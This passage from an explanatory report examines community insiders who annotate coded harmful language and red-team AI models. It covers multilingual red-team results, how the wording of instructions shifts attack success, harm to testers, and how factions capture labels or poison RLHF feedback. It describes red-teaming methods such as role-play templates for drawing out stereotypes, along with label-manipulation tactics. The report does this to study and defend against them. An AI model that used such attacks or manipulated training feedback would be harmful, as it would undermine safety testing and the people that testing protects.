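IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but warns that the results are only indicative. The percentages leave out the replies that nobody flagged, so they are not failure rates. The scorers also differed, with staff connected with IMDA judging the English replies and an annotator from each country judging those in that country's language. The country annotators may have recognised more bias or been more lenient with the testers.

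Microsoft's test results were more reassuring. Its Phi-3.5 models had safety training only in English, but still refused harmful requests surprisingly well in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. These findings may not conflict, because refusing an openly harmful request is easier than avoiding a local stereotype, and IMDA named Mandarin as one of two languages in which the models did not do clearly worse than in English.

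In one Thai example, a model accepted a false and insulting explanation of an idiom that Thai speakers often use for someone whose skill comes from long experience. A local annotator can recognize the error, but the reply would look reasonable to anyone who didn't know the idiom.

But no group of outsiders took the same test, so we can't tell how many of these faults they would have missed. The exercise also didn't test extremist, drug or self-harm slang. IMDA made recommendations to developers and planned to build automated tests from the conversations, but it describes no resulting change to the four models, which newer models have since replaced. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that the next round had more than 80 participants from 14 countries. That round tested whether AI apps leak data, so we can't tell from it whether models have become less biased.

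Humane Intelligence also helped organise the 2023 contest at DEF CON. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the organisers' argument that social harms depend on context, and that a larger audience can supply more of it. But a large audience may not supply the context a team needs. Weidinger and colleagues sorted 3,883 of the contest's conversations and placed only 230 under the themes of racism and hatred of demographic groups. Many more were about passwords, personal data and how the models had been trained.

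In another exercise, Humane Intelligence and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology brought together about 40 AI researchers, who found 139 new ways to break leading systems. The results were never published, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, so outsiders can't check what the testers found or whether developers fixed it.

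Humane Intelligence ran its one exercise on extremist content with the counter-terrorism company Revontulet. *Programs and services*, a page about the organisation's work, describes the exercise as a challenge to uncover hidden far-right propaganda. Participants worked on image-analysis software, so the challenge provides no evidence about how a chatbot responds to extremist slang.

### How instructions steer testers

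The instructions organisers give also affect what testers find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to several hundred words, and they differed in whether they defined harm in detail or left testers to decide what counted as harmful.

The researchers then measured the effect of such differences. They took instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker used each set to write 100 attacks, which the researchers ran against five models. Another model judged whether each attack succeeded. After removing failed runs, the researchers had 20,812 results.

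| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Examples given / not given | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Harm defined / not defined | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of a successful attack nearly as much as the choice of model did. A typical change in the kind of harm shifted those odds by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of model. If an exercise reports few faults of a certain kind, the model may therefore be safe, or the testers may have had poor instructions for finding them.

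The figures for examples and definitions are less secure than those for the kind of harm. The researchers compared exercises that already had examples and definitions with exercises that didn't, rather than adding or removing them themselves. With only five original exercises, some other difference between them could explain the gap. Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more advanced model and found the same patterns, but they used the same five originals, so the problem remains.

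No people took part as testers, either. A person might copy an example less closely than a model does, or ignore a long definition. But the original instructions all came from exercises with human testers, so their wording plausibly affected those testers too.

For coded language, a higher success rate could be misleading. If organisers give insiders a list of known codes as examples, the insiders may produce many successful variations on that list and never mention a newer code. To discover new codes, organisers could start with an open request and show the examples only in a second round. Comparing the rounds would show how much the list had narrowed the testers' ideas.

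Definitions may also help annotators but hinder testers. Röttger and colleagues found that detailed rules made annotators agree much more often, while in this experiment definitions were associated with fewer successful attacks. A team could give its annotators the full definition and leave its testers freer to explore.

### Are these exercises for show?

In 2024 Feffer and other colleagues published a paper on whether red-teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theatre reassures people without making them safer. According to the later study by Feffer and colleagues, the paper argued that red-teaming lacks structure and common standards, and it listed questions that organisers should answer about their choices. Without such answers, a company can announce that it has tested a model without revealing much about what the test could have found.

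Inviting insiders can make a test more reassuring without changing it. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of test prompts. From their review of earlier research, they conclude that affected communities are often absent from such work or have only a token role, and that organisations may consult users and advocacy groups but keep the decisions for themselves. They also say that coded hate speech is among the harms that rarely become a formal part of testing.

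In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept much of this criticism but still think the exercises are worth running. They conducted 26 interviews and observed three public events. They point out that the public usually gets to test only finished systems and has no say during development. They want people to take part earlier, and they want organisers to examine the company that builds a model and the society that will use it, as well as the model's replies.

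Involving insiders earlier would matter for coded language. Suppose a company's rules treat every use of a slur as hateful. Gay testers who join after the rules are written can report that the model refuses to discuss a reclaimed slur, but the company may record the refusal as correct. If the testers had helped write the rules, the same refusal could count as a fault.

Singh and colleagues also value public events because they teach people how AI systems fail. This is a good reason to hold an event even if it uncovers nothing new. However, holding an event does not show that the model has become safer, and a company that claims it does can be accused of holding the event for show.

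The critics can't assume that nothing changed just because a company published little. Developers sometimes withhold test material because other people could misuse it. But Feffer and colleagues suggest that developers who can't publish their instructions should at least describe them, including their length and whether they defined harm or gave examples. A company could also report how many separate faults its insiders found, how many it fixed, and how the model did when tested again. The second test would need new phrases, preferably from different insiders, because a model can learn to handle the reported codes and still misread new ones.

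## What does the work cost the insiders who do it?

Insiders who label posts or provoke a chatbot may spend hours reading insults to their own group, or posts about an addiction they have only just overcome. They may also risk their privacy, income or safety. Researchers have measured some effects on mood and mental health, mostly in people who were not working as insiders. They have studied the risks to privacy, income and safety much less.

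### Provoking insults to your own group

The most direct evidence comes from South Korea, where Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul for *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. Koreans have a derogatory word for these universities, *jibangdae*, and often assume that people who attended them are less able. The prejudice affects hiring, dating and marriage.

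The researchers advertised on two online communities and warned applicants about offensive content, and 117 people responded. The researchers asked them about past experiences of the stereotype and about symptoms of trauma. They turned away seven applicants who reported symptoms such as disturbed sleep, emotional numbness or constant watchfulness, and told them where to find counselling. They paid each of the 20 people they chose $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours.

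After a short lesson on AI bias, participants spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce stereotypes about regional universities. They could adapt templates, such as one for making the chatbot play a prejudiced character. One participant, a private tutor, had the chatbot play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then mocks the tutor to a friend.

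Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. No outsiders tried the same task, so the success rate doesn't show what belonging to the group added. The researchers also gave participants questionnaires immediately before and after the 45-minute session.

| Measure | Change | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
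| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Stigma consciousness (expecting others to judge them by their group) | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem (how they see their group and think others see it) | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | | 0.24 |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | | 0.71 |

The effect size here is the average change in distress divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which measures how much they varied from person to person. If the changes followed a bell curve, an effect size of 1.08 would mean that about 17 of the 20 people became more distressed. It shows that the rise was consistent, but not how large it was in points.

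The fall in collective self-esteem is the least certain of the four significant changes. The study had only 20 people, so the true effect size could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.9. The p-value was 0.049, and researchers who test several measures will sometimes get a value that low by chance.

The interviews suggest why participants' view of their group's standing might have worsened. One participant said the chatbot's replies felt "like the whole world is speaking to me", because the chatbot was trained on what people write. Several concluded that other people privately agreed with the insults. Some participants were relieved when attacks failed, but one person whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of repeatedly trying to make the chatbot call them inferior.

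Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame, fear for their future, and accepting the insults instead of disputing them. Yet 14 said that 45 minutes was too short. Many were proud of their skill, felt better able to question what chatbots tell them, and hoped that their work would protect others.

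One of the five said they were hurt by the replies but proud of having completed the attack. A project therefore can't assume that an enthusiastic volunteer is unharmed.

The evidence for a greater sense of agency is weaker than the evidence for distress. It comes from interviews with the researchers who ran the session and had presented the task as a way to make AI safer. The questionnaires did not measure agency, and the two measures most likely to reflect a benefit, individual self-esteem and positive emotions, did not rise.

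### Would outsiders feel the same?

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group or later follow-up. Participants filled in the second questionnaire before the meditation break and the debriefing, so it is unclear whether their distress eased within the hour or lasted for weeks. The researchers offered information about free counselling for a week afterwards, and nobody reported lasting distress. This is reassuring, but some may have struggled without saying so.

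The study included no outsiders, so it can't show that insiders suffer more. Another Korean experiment suggests that hateful text upsets most people who have to read it. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 80 people, 11 of whom had moderated online communities, judge 100 news comments, half of them hateful. The researchers did not choose participants for belonging to a targeted group. On a scale that subtracts negative feelings from positive ones, the average score fell from more than 10 to less than 3 in all four groups of participants.

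Some of the distress among the regional students and graduates was therefore probably the ordinary effect of hostile material. Insults to their own group may have added to it. One participant in the *HateBuffer* experiment said that hatred of their own gender would hurt more if they could see whom it targeted, but the experiment did not measure this.

Researchers could measure how much more distressing red-teaming is for insiders by recruiting graduates of both regional and Seoul universities. Each participant would try to make a model produce stereotypes about regional universities in one session and about an unrelated group in another. If only the regional graduates found the first session more distressing than the second, the likely reason would be that they belong to the group being stereotyped. Questionnaires a week and a month later would show whether the difference lasted.

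### Moderators and professional testers

Content moderators do similar work for much longer. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled ordinary data or provided technical support. Participants filled in questionnaires, and trained interviewers assessed them for psychiatric disorders, including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

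| | Moderators | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26% | 15% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 42% | 31% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 1 of 19 | 0 of 26 |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 3 of 19 | 0 of 26 |
| Past major depression, by interview | 11 of 19 | 7 of 26 |

The differences on the questionnaires could be due to chance. The interviews are clearer evidence of worse health among moderators, but three people account for the whole difference in current mood disorders. Interviewers also gave moderators much higher scores for PTSD symptoms. However, they rated these symptoms only in people who had experienced a qualifying trauma, which could include seeing disturbing material at work. All 19 moderators but only one person in the comparison group qualified, so the method itself created part of the difference.

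Gauthier and colleagues also surveyed 166 moderators who worked for contractors, mainly in India, the Philippines and Latin America. About 26% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48% above the cut-off for depression. These rates are worrying but probably overstate how many had a disorder. In the US group, the questionnaire indicated PTSD in five moderators, but interviewers diagnosed it in one.

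Nobody assessed either group before they started the job, so the work may have made the moderators ill, or people who had already been depressed may have been more likely to become moderators. Three months later, the US moderators still had more PTSD symptoms than the comparison group, but no longer differed significantly in depression. Longer studies are scarce, and *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) relies instead on research about emergency dispatchers, journalists and social workers.

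Red-teamers may face an additional risk because they help create the harmful material. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that acting out harm can distress people even when they know nobody gets hurt. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. The participants showed physical signs of stress, though less when the learner communicated only by text.

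*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) has no new measurements of red-teamers and found little research on the psychological effects of their work. The earlier findings it cites are mixed. In one study, people felt worse about themselves the better they were at red-teaming, but testers for Anthropic felt positive about their tasks.

Red-teaming may feel uncomfortably familiar to former members of a community that uses coded language. Pendse and colleagues give the example of a tester who adopts a white supremacist's point of view and coded language. They suggest borrowing a technique from actors, who learn to think of a character as a separate person. That may be harder for a former extremist, who would be playing someone they used to be. Speaking that way again might revive old loyalties or shame, or it might confirm how far the person has moved on. No study described here has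 tested this.

### Self-harm, eating disorders and addiction

*Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* describes a randomised trial in schools, where students who answered questions about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than those who did not. Among students with depression, substance use or a past suicide attempt, those who answered the questions were less distressed. In a survey cited by *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, however, 65% of ethics committee members feared that research asking about suicide could increase the risk.

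*Longitudinal studies support the safety and ethics of virtual reality suicide* cites a review of many studies that found no significant effect of study procedures on distress or suicidal thoughts. Another review found a small fall in suicidal thoughts after people saw suicide-related content. *Understanding suicidal transitions in Australian adults* reports that even repeated and intensive questions did not increase distress in high-risk groups.

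These findings are a good reason not to exclude everyone with a history of self-harm, but they don't show that annotation is safe for them. Many participants find it a relief when a researcher asks about their own experience and listens to the answer. Annotators instead read strangers' accounts, often alone and by the hundred, and usually can't help the people who wrote them. Also, most laboratory studies of suicide used material of low or moderate intensity, which might not include detailed posts about wounds or methods.

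An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If 95 of 100 annotators become one point less distressed and the other five become ten points more distressed, average distress still falls by about half a point. *What do young adolescents think about taking part in longitudinal self-harm research?* cites a year-long school study in which students whose mental health worsened came to view taking part more negatively. A project that measures wellbeing only at the start could miss annotators who get worse later.

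The findings apply even less well to eating disorders and addiction, because the research is about suicide and self-harm and doesn't measure whether people in recovery relapse after labelling posts. The material may tempt them. An annotator recovering from an eating disorder may want to join in when a pro-eating disorder video invites viewers to post their weight. Someone labelling drug advertisements may learn who is selling and how to contact them. A project could reduce this last risk by removing usernames and contact details before annotators see the posts.

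### Being identified

Small panels make it easier to work out who the annotators are. For *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had nine people label YouTube comments about gender, three each in India, Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers describe each country's team as a whole to keep readers from identifying individuals. But even a team's ages, sexes and fields of study may be enough for a colleague to recognise someone.

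They also released each annotator's individual labels, which helps researchers who study disagreement but puts the annotators' privacy at risk. If the released data show which labels came from the same person, anyone who identifies that person can see how they judged every comment. A project could give each annotator a different code number for each batch, but that would make it harder to study one person's judgements over time.

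### Retaliation and legal risk

Members of a hostile community have a motive to punish someone who explains their codes. The danger is greatest when few people could have supplied the explanation. An annotation that draws on detailed local knowledge, like those by the former gang members in Chicago, could identify its author even if it doesn't carry a name. None of the studies described here measures how often insiders face threats, so a project can't assume the risk is small.

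Employers can also pressure testers who find too much. *Organization Matters*, a 2025 study, draws on interviews with 17 people involved in red-teaming in China. One described a boss who hinted that the testers should let the defending team win, to avoid trouble later. Testers on short contracts may find such pressure hard to resist.

Annotators also face legal risks. Police might want to know who explained the Chicago tweet about an alleged killing, and how he knew. Someone who explains the current slang for a pill may reveal that they bought one. In some countries, annotators could break the law by opening terrorist manuals or images of child sexual abuse that a coded post links to.

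A promise of confidentiality may not protect insiders. Boston College's Belfast Project recorded the memories of former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland and promised to keep each interview secret until the interviewee died. In 2011, the US government subpoenaed recordings on behalf of the British authorities, and the courts later ordered the college to hand some of them over. The project collected oral history, not labels, but a company that keeps its annotators' names and explanations could face a similar demand. The safest course is to collect as little as possible and to tell insiders beforehand what the company might have to disclose.

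### Low pay and speaking for a group

Each *GENDIS* annotator labelled 3,200 comments in about 10 to 12 hours, or one every 11 to 14 seconds. They earned about $4.40 a day in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and $10.47 to $13.92 in Kenya. If a paid day lasted eight hours, they earned roughly $0.55 to $1.74 an hour. The Korean red-teamers received about $15 to $19 an hour. Living costs explain part of this difference, but the *GENDIS* work required local knowledge that was no less specialised.

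Professional moderators have a similar pay gap. In the surveys by Gauthier and colleagues, 79% of the international moderators earned $30,000 a year or less, while 58% of those in the United States earned at least $90,000. Low pay also weakens the other protections, because people who need the money may keep working when they should stop.

Insiders may also feel they have to represent everyone like them. One Korean participant felt guilty about using other students' experiences of discrimination as their own. Another said their wounds had to accumulate for AI to become more ethical. A project can ease this burden by asking people to answer only for themselves, as Chance and colleagues did in their study of reclaimed slurs.

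Demographic matching adds to the problem by sending each group the material most likely to hurt its members. Informal assignment can have a similar result. One woman interviewed for *Organization Matters* said her company gradually moved all testing for AI-generated pornography to women after men complained that the work affected their lives. Managers considered the women more stable and less likely to quit. This is one person's account of one company, but it shows how an employer can treat a group's supposed strengths as a reason to give its members the worst work.

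### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Kim and colleagues promised full pay to anyone who stopped early. This removes a financial reason to continue, but people don't always stop when they should. Only one participant finished early, by ten minutes, so at least four of the five with worrying reactions worked to the end. Someone else therefore needs to watch for signs of distress and have the authority to end a session. Researchers trained in counselling psychology did this in the Korean study, although its design can't show how much harm they prevented.

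It is also unclear how many hours of exposure are safe. In both groups of moderators that Gauthier and colleagues studied, the hours spent on disturbing content did not predict symptoms. But most of the moderators spent about four hours a day or less on it, perhaps because employers had set limits, so the study could not show the effects of longer exposure. Earlier surveys cited in the study linked more exposure to more distress. Limits are a sensible precaution, but the Korean participants became distressed in 45 minutes.

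The evidence for counselling is weaker than its popularity suggests. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey in which moderators who talked to their colleagues, or who had mental health services available, were less distressed, but those who used the services were not less distressed. Counselling may still help, since the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek it. Some moderators also feared that counsellors would tell their employer what they said. They might trust a counsellor independent of the company more.

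Secrecy can cut people off from informal support. In the international survey, moderators who had told fewer people about their job tended to have more symptoms of depression, though the smaller US group showed no such pattern. This may be because talking helps or because depressed people talk less. A confidentiality agreement can protect codes and test results while leaving people free to say how the work affects them.

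Debriefing could plausibly help insiders, but it is largely untested for this work. Pendse and colleagues borrow it from theatre, where actors discuss a disturbing role after playing it to separate themselves from it. The Korean study included a debriefing but no measurements after it.

The *HateBuffer* experiment tested software that softens the text. It compared unaltered comments with versions that hid the target, paraphrased offensive words, or did both but let people reveal the original. Three-quarters of those who saw only the paraphrased version felt that it protected them, but none of the versions significantly reduced negative feelings or fatigue. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

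Softening comments can also interfere with the job. Park and colleagues found that people who saw the altered comments rated the hatred as less severe, although they were about as accurate at deciding which comments to remove. Coded language poses a bigger problem, because the software has to interpret a phrase correctly before it can paraphrase it. If it interpreted "roping" as romance, as Llama 3.3 did, it would erase the reference to suicide that the project hired an insider to recognise.

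### Does screening remove the people who know most?

Screening may exclude the people a project most needs. Someone who stopped using drugs last month knows the current slang better than someone who stopped ten years ago, but may be more likely to relapse. Someone who has just left a violent movement may know its newest codes and also be the most afraid of it.

Screening seems to have done little harm to the Korean study. The researchers turned away only seven of 117 applicants for trauma symptoms, and everyone they accepted had experience of the stereotype. But the same rule might exclude many former gang members or people with a history of self-harm, for whom poor sleep and constant watchfulness may be common. Screening also meant that the study measured distress only in people the researchers had already judged fit to take part, and others might have reacted more strongly.

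Excluding people solely because of painful past experiences is hard to justify. *Adolescents’ reactions to participating in ethically sensitive research* cites a study of people who had recently suffered physical or sexual abuse, in which 6% regretted taking part and 45% found it beneficial. This suggests many people with painful experiences can judge for themselves whether to join a study, although taking part in that study differs from labelling abusive posts for weeks. A project has better grounds for screening based on a person's present condition and the particular task.

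The task can also change to suit the person. Someone in early recovery might spend an hour explaining a list of terms, with a counsellor nearby, instead of reading thousands of posts. Outsiders would then do most of the reading, as the students did in Chicago, and ask only about the phrases they could not understand.

A project can also measure how much knowledge it loses by screening applicants. Before deciding whom to accept, it could ask every applicant to define the same short list of terms, without showing them any disturbing posts. If the people it turned away knew many terms that the accepted applicants didn't, it could offer them the shorter task to keep some of that knowledge.

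## Can the labels be captured by a faction or turned against the community?

Screening can protect annotators from harm, but it can't ensure that they label honestly or that other people use their labels as promised. Capture happens when a faction, a gatekeeper or an institution with its own interest controls the labels. It differs from honest bias, in which annotators report what they really think. Capture can happen in four main ways.

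| Who takes control | What they do | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Community members | Mislabel posts on purpose, to protect their own speech or attack someone else's | Simulations of malicious annotators and raters |
| A gatekeeping organisation | Chooses who speaks for the community | A faction's takeover of the Croatian Wikipedia |
| The company that runs the project | Uses insiders to lend approval to decisions it has already made | Critiques of token participation |
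| Police or other third parties | Use the labels to watch the community | Police monitoring of social media |

All of this evidence is indirect, since none of the research described here documents a real case of anyone capturing insiders' annotations. Such cases may be rare, or they may go unnoticed because captured labels can look like ordinary agreement.

### How two votes can swing a panel

Suppose five community members vote on a harmful post and the majority decides. Honest members each recognise the harm 80% of the time, independently of one another. Coordinated dissenters always vote "harmless" to protect the post.

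| Coordinated dissenters | Honest votes needed | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 94% |
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 82% |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 51% |
| 3 | Impossible | 0% |

If two members of a five-person panel dissent, a post is labelled harmful only when all three honest members recognise the harm. If each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, this happens 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The dissenters can vote honestly on everything else, so if the posts they want to protect make up 2% of the collection, the panel's overall accuracy falls by less than one percentage point.

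Letting a single vote mark a post as harmful, as the Chicago project did for aggression, would stop a faction from keeping harmful posts unflagged. At least one of the three honest members will flag such a post 99% of the time. But the rule also lets any one person get harmless speech flagged.

### Malicious labels in simulations

Research on malicious annotators relies heavily on simulated people. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) assigned messages with known labels to imaginary users, half of whom were "trolls". When the trolls reversed 80% of their labels, a classifier trained on the data had an error rate of 31%, compared with 4% when all users were honest. The best filter cut the error rate to 12%. It removed users whose labels conflicted too often with a model's predictions, then removed suspicious labels from the remaining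 users.

The filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28% against "gaslight trolls", who submitted only subtly harmful messages and labelled them all as safe. Of all the simulated trolls, these most resemble members of a speaking community who want their coded posts to stay online. A filter that depends on a model's predictions is also a weak defence if the model can't recognise the code.

In a related tactic, coordinated flagging, a group reports posts together to get them removed. The closest measurements are of Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which volunteers write notes to correct misleading posts and rate each other's notes. The system publishes a note if people who usually disagree find it helpful. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the system's real software on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes.

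In one simulation, about 20% of the raters worked together against notes with a particular leaning. They suppressed all the helpful ones and had no effect on the rest. The software removes raters who often disagree with its decisions. But in another simulation, where bad raters voted down every helpful note, this filter failed once they made up about 12% of raters, because their votes were by then changing the decisions it checked them against.

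Insiders' judgements can also train a chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between replies and the chatbot learns to give the kind they prefer. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the worst case, one dishonest labeller can almost completely spoil the result of an existing method by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about. A method that ensures nobody can gain by lying prevents this, but with five labellers it may achieve only a fifth of the best possible overall satisfaction.

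*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) is more reassuring. It shows that labellers gain nothing by lying if they can misreport only which reply they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. But both papers are about people who misstate their preferences. Members who want to keep a code secret can vote for the reply that gets its meaning wrong without lying, because they prefer that reply. A method that rewards honest preferences gives them no reason to explain the code.

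### What checks can detect

A project can hide test items with known answers among the posts. Suppose ten of them contain the code that the dissenters want to protect. An honest member who recognises harm 80% of the time would have about a 3% chance of getting five or more wrong, while a dissenter would get all ten wrong.

Dissenters can pass quality checks if they know which items are tests. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that colluding workers can identify the test items because their number is limited. A project therefore needs to keep adding new test items, though it still can't test anyone on a code it hasn't discovered.

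Mixed panels make it harder for one faction to hold several votes. A panel might include people from rival factions, people who joined the community at different times, and an outsider who has learned the vocabulary. Assigning posts at random also helps, because it prevents raters from choosing what they label. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the share of coordinated raters needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%. The system was easier to manipulate when raters were polarised or chose notes according to which side the notes favoured.

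Rotating people between panels also keeps allies apart. If a pool of 25 annotators includes two dissenters, only one in 30 random panels of five will contain both. Rotation helps less when dissenters are numerous. If they make up 20% of a large pool, the majority on a random panel will recognise a harmful post only 75% of the time.

Publishing each annotator's labels, instead of only the majority's, can expose a voting bloc. In the five-person example, two honest members would agree on 68% of harmful posts, and two dissenters would agree on all of them. An honest member and a dissenter would agree on 20%. But a sincere minority with a shared view could produce the same pattern, so the team should ask people for their reasons before accusing them. The team must also weigh the benefit of publishing individual labels against the risk that someone will identify the annotators.

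A sudden change in the totals can be another warning. When coordinated raters made up more than 20% of the simulated volunteers, the share of targeted notes that the system published fell from about 20% to 1%. An annotation team could watch for a similar fall in how many posts its annotators flag for a particular code, though this might also mean that the community has stopped using the code.

### Why test items fail in disputes about norms

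Test items work when the team knows the right answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends choosing questions whose answers are highly certain. The team could use "Does 'roping' mean suicide on this forum?" but not "Should a gay man's use of a reclaimed slur count as hateful?", because gay men disagree about the second question.

If a company writes an answer key for the second question to prevent capture by members, it will test whether annotators agree with its policy. It may then remove sincere dissenters for poor performance, report high agreement among those who remain, and so capture the labels itself.

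Statistics can't settle the dispute either. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) describes a program that sorted messages into two groups using the pattern of simulated users' votes. It recovered the right labels with high accuracy even when 90% of users were trolls who reversed nearly all their labels, because labels that are consistently reversed are as informative as correct ones. But the votes didn't show which group was safe. Ilagan writes that "trust has to be put somewhere", and the program had to assume that the larger group was safe. That assumption could easily be wrong for posts chosen because they contained a coded term.

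*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) shows that a few of the organiser's own judgements can be enough to find the best items in a collection, even when most raters are unreliable and work together. This approach depends on trusting the organiser. It is useful if the organiser can establish the facts, but in a dispute about norms it makes the organiser's opinion decisive.

### How a faction captured the Croatian Wikipedia

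The best-known capture of a volunteer community happened at an encyclopaedia rather than an annotation project. From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. For several years, its Jasenovac article described the concentration and extermination camp, run by Croatia's wartime fascist regime, as a collection and labour camp. *Croatian WP Disinformation Assessment* (2021), published by the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Wikipedia, calls this "project capture".

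In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) examine why a faction captured the Croatian Wikipedia but not the Serbian one. They interviewed 15 people who knew the two editions or worked across Wikipedia. According to those people, the Croatian administrators gave powerful positions to friends, agreed on decisions in private chats and used fake accounts to rig elections. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, citing a policy against hate speech.

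The Serbian edition had recruited much more openly. One of its founders gave administrator rights to people who kept editing for a month. It had similar numbers of liberal and right-wing editors, so neither side could easily take over. It also had written rules for removing administrators, and only people with recent edits and accounts at least three months old could vote.

This explanation is plausible, but it depends on two cases and people's memories. The Serbian edition also had more active editors, about 318 a month compared with 181 for the Croatian edition, which would have made it harder to control. Volunteers eventually removed many of the Croatian administrators. The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reported a warning that banned users might return under new accounts.

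Annotators usually can't block one another, so the comparison better fits the people who choose them. In Chicago, the director of one violence-prevention organisation selected both formers. Nothing suggests he chose badly, and he knew whom the researchers could trust. But if he had favoured one neighbourhood or one view of gang life, the researchers would have been unlikely to notice. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that two people may not represent everything the community understands.

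A project can reduce its dependence on any one organisation by recruiting annotators through several organisations and an open call. It also needs written rules about who can dismiss an annotator, and someone outside the recruiting organisations to hear appeals.

### When a company wants only approval

A company can also capture a project without changing any labels. It can hire insiders after settling the categories, ignore their objections, and then announce that the community took part. Critics call this "participation-washing". *First Ask Then Act (FATA)*, by Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, takes the term from earlier research.

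Ferrando and colleagues propose consulting the community before collecting any data. Researchers would hold small group discussions, then run a larger survey to see how widely the community shares the views raised in them. They would use the answers to help decide which posts to collect, how to define the labels and whom to hire as annotators.

The proposal has weaknesses, some of which its creators admit. Researchers may unintentionally choose participants who resemble their own friends, and surveys with fixed answers can oversimplify people's views. A more basic problem is that the process always ends with a dataset. Consulting people first gives them a say in how a project proceeds, but not necessarily the right to refuse it.

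Chance and Chang warn in *Re-imagining Virtual Communities* that researchers often have to justify community involvement to their institutions by promising better systems. An institution may then declare success when a model's scores improve, even if nothing has changed for the community. A company could make its claims easier to check by publishing its plans before it consults anyone, then listing which plans the insiders changed and which objections it rejected.

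### Who should control the data?

Chance and Chang go further than consultation. Their checklist for research on Black Twitter, an informal network of Black users, draws on Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should decide how others collect, use and share data about them. Chance and Chang recommend removing identifying details and requiring other researchers to explain why they want access. For data from a closed group, they would give the group's leaders control over storage and sharing.

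This would give a community a real say over how others use its words, but it can create a gatekeeper. A group's leaders may belong to one faction, as they did on the Croatian Wikipedia, and some communities have no obvious leaders. The 12 Black social media users surveyed by Chance and Chang disagreed about whether the n-word belongs to African Americans or to the wider African diaspora. People who disagree about whose word it is would probably also disagree about who can consent to research on it.

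A community's right to refuse is also easier to defend in some cases than in others. Any individual should be able to turn down the work or stop doing it. But a veto for the whole community would let the members of a white supremacist forum block research into their threats against other people. People who self-harm or use drugs have a much stronger claim to a veto, because they would bear most of the harm if someone misused the data. A project could let representatives of these groups, including ordinary members as well as moderators, vote on each new use of the data, and could set a date when its permission expires.

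### Keeping labels from the police

The Chicago researchers decided to share their data and methods with community violence-prevention organisations but not with the police, for two main reasons. Frey and colleagues cite evidence that practices such as social media surveillance and stop-and-frisk searches lead to disproportionate police contact and imprisonment for people of colour, and they feared that police would use the project's work in the same way. They also depended on organisations whose clients trust that asking for help won't lead to arrest. Sharing the data with police could have destroyed that trust and ended the partnerships that helped the project find its formers.

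Other researchers can get the data only by applying and signing an agreement. The team also removed identifying details from nearly all the tweets it published and altered them so that a search would not find the originals.

Police could use insiders' labels to monitor a community. Frey and colleagues report that New York police monitored the social media activity of children as young as 10. They don't report that any police force used such labels, so this risk is an inference from how police already use social media.

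The labels would also have been a poor fit for police work because the team designed them for outreach. Mistaking a song lyric for a threat may lead to an arrest when police use the labels, rather than an unnecessary conversation with a social worker.

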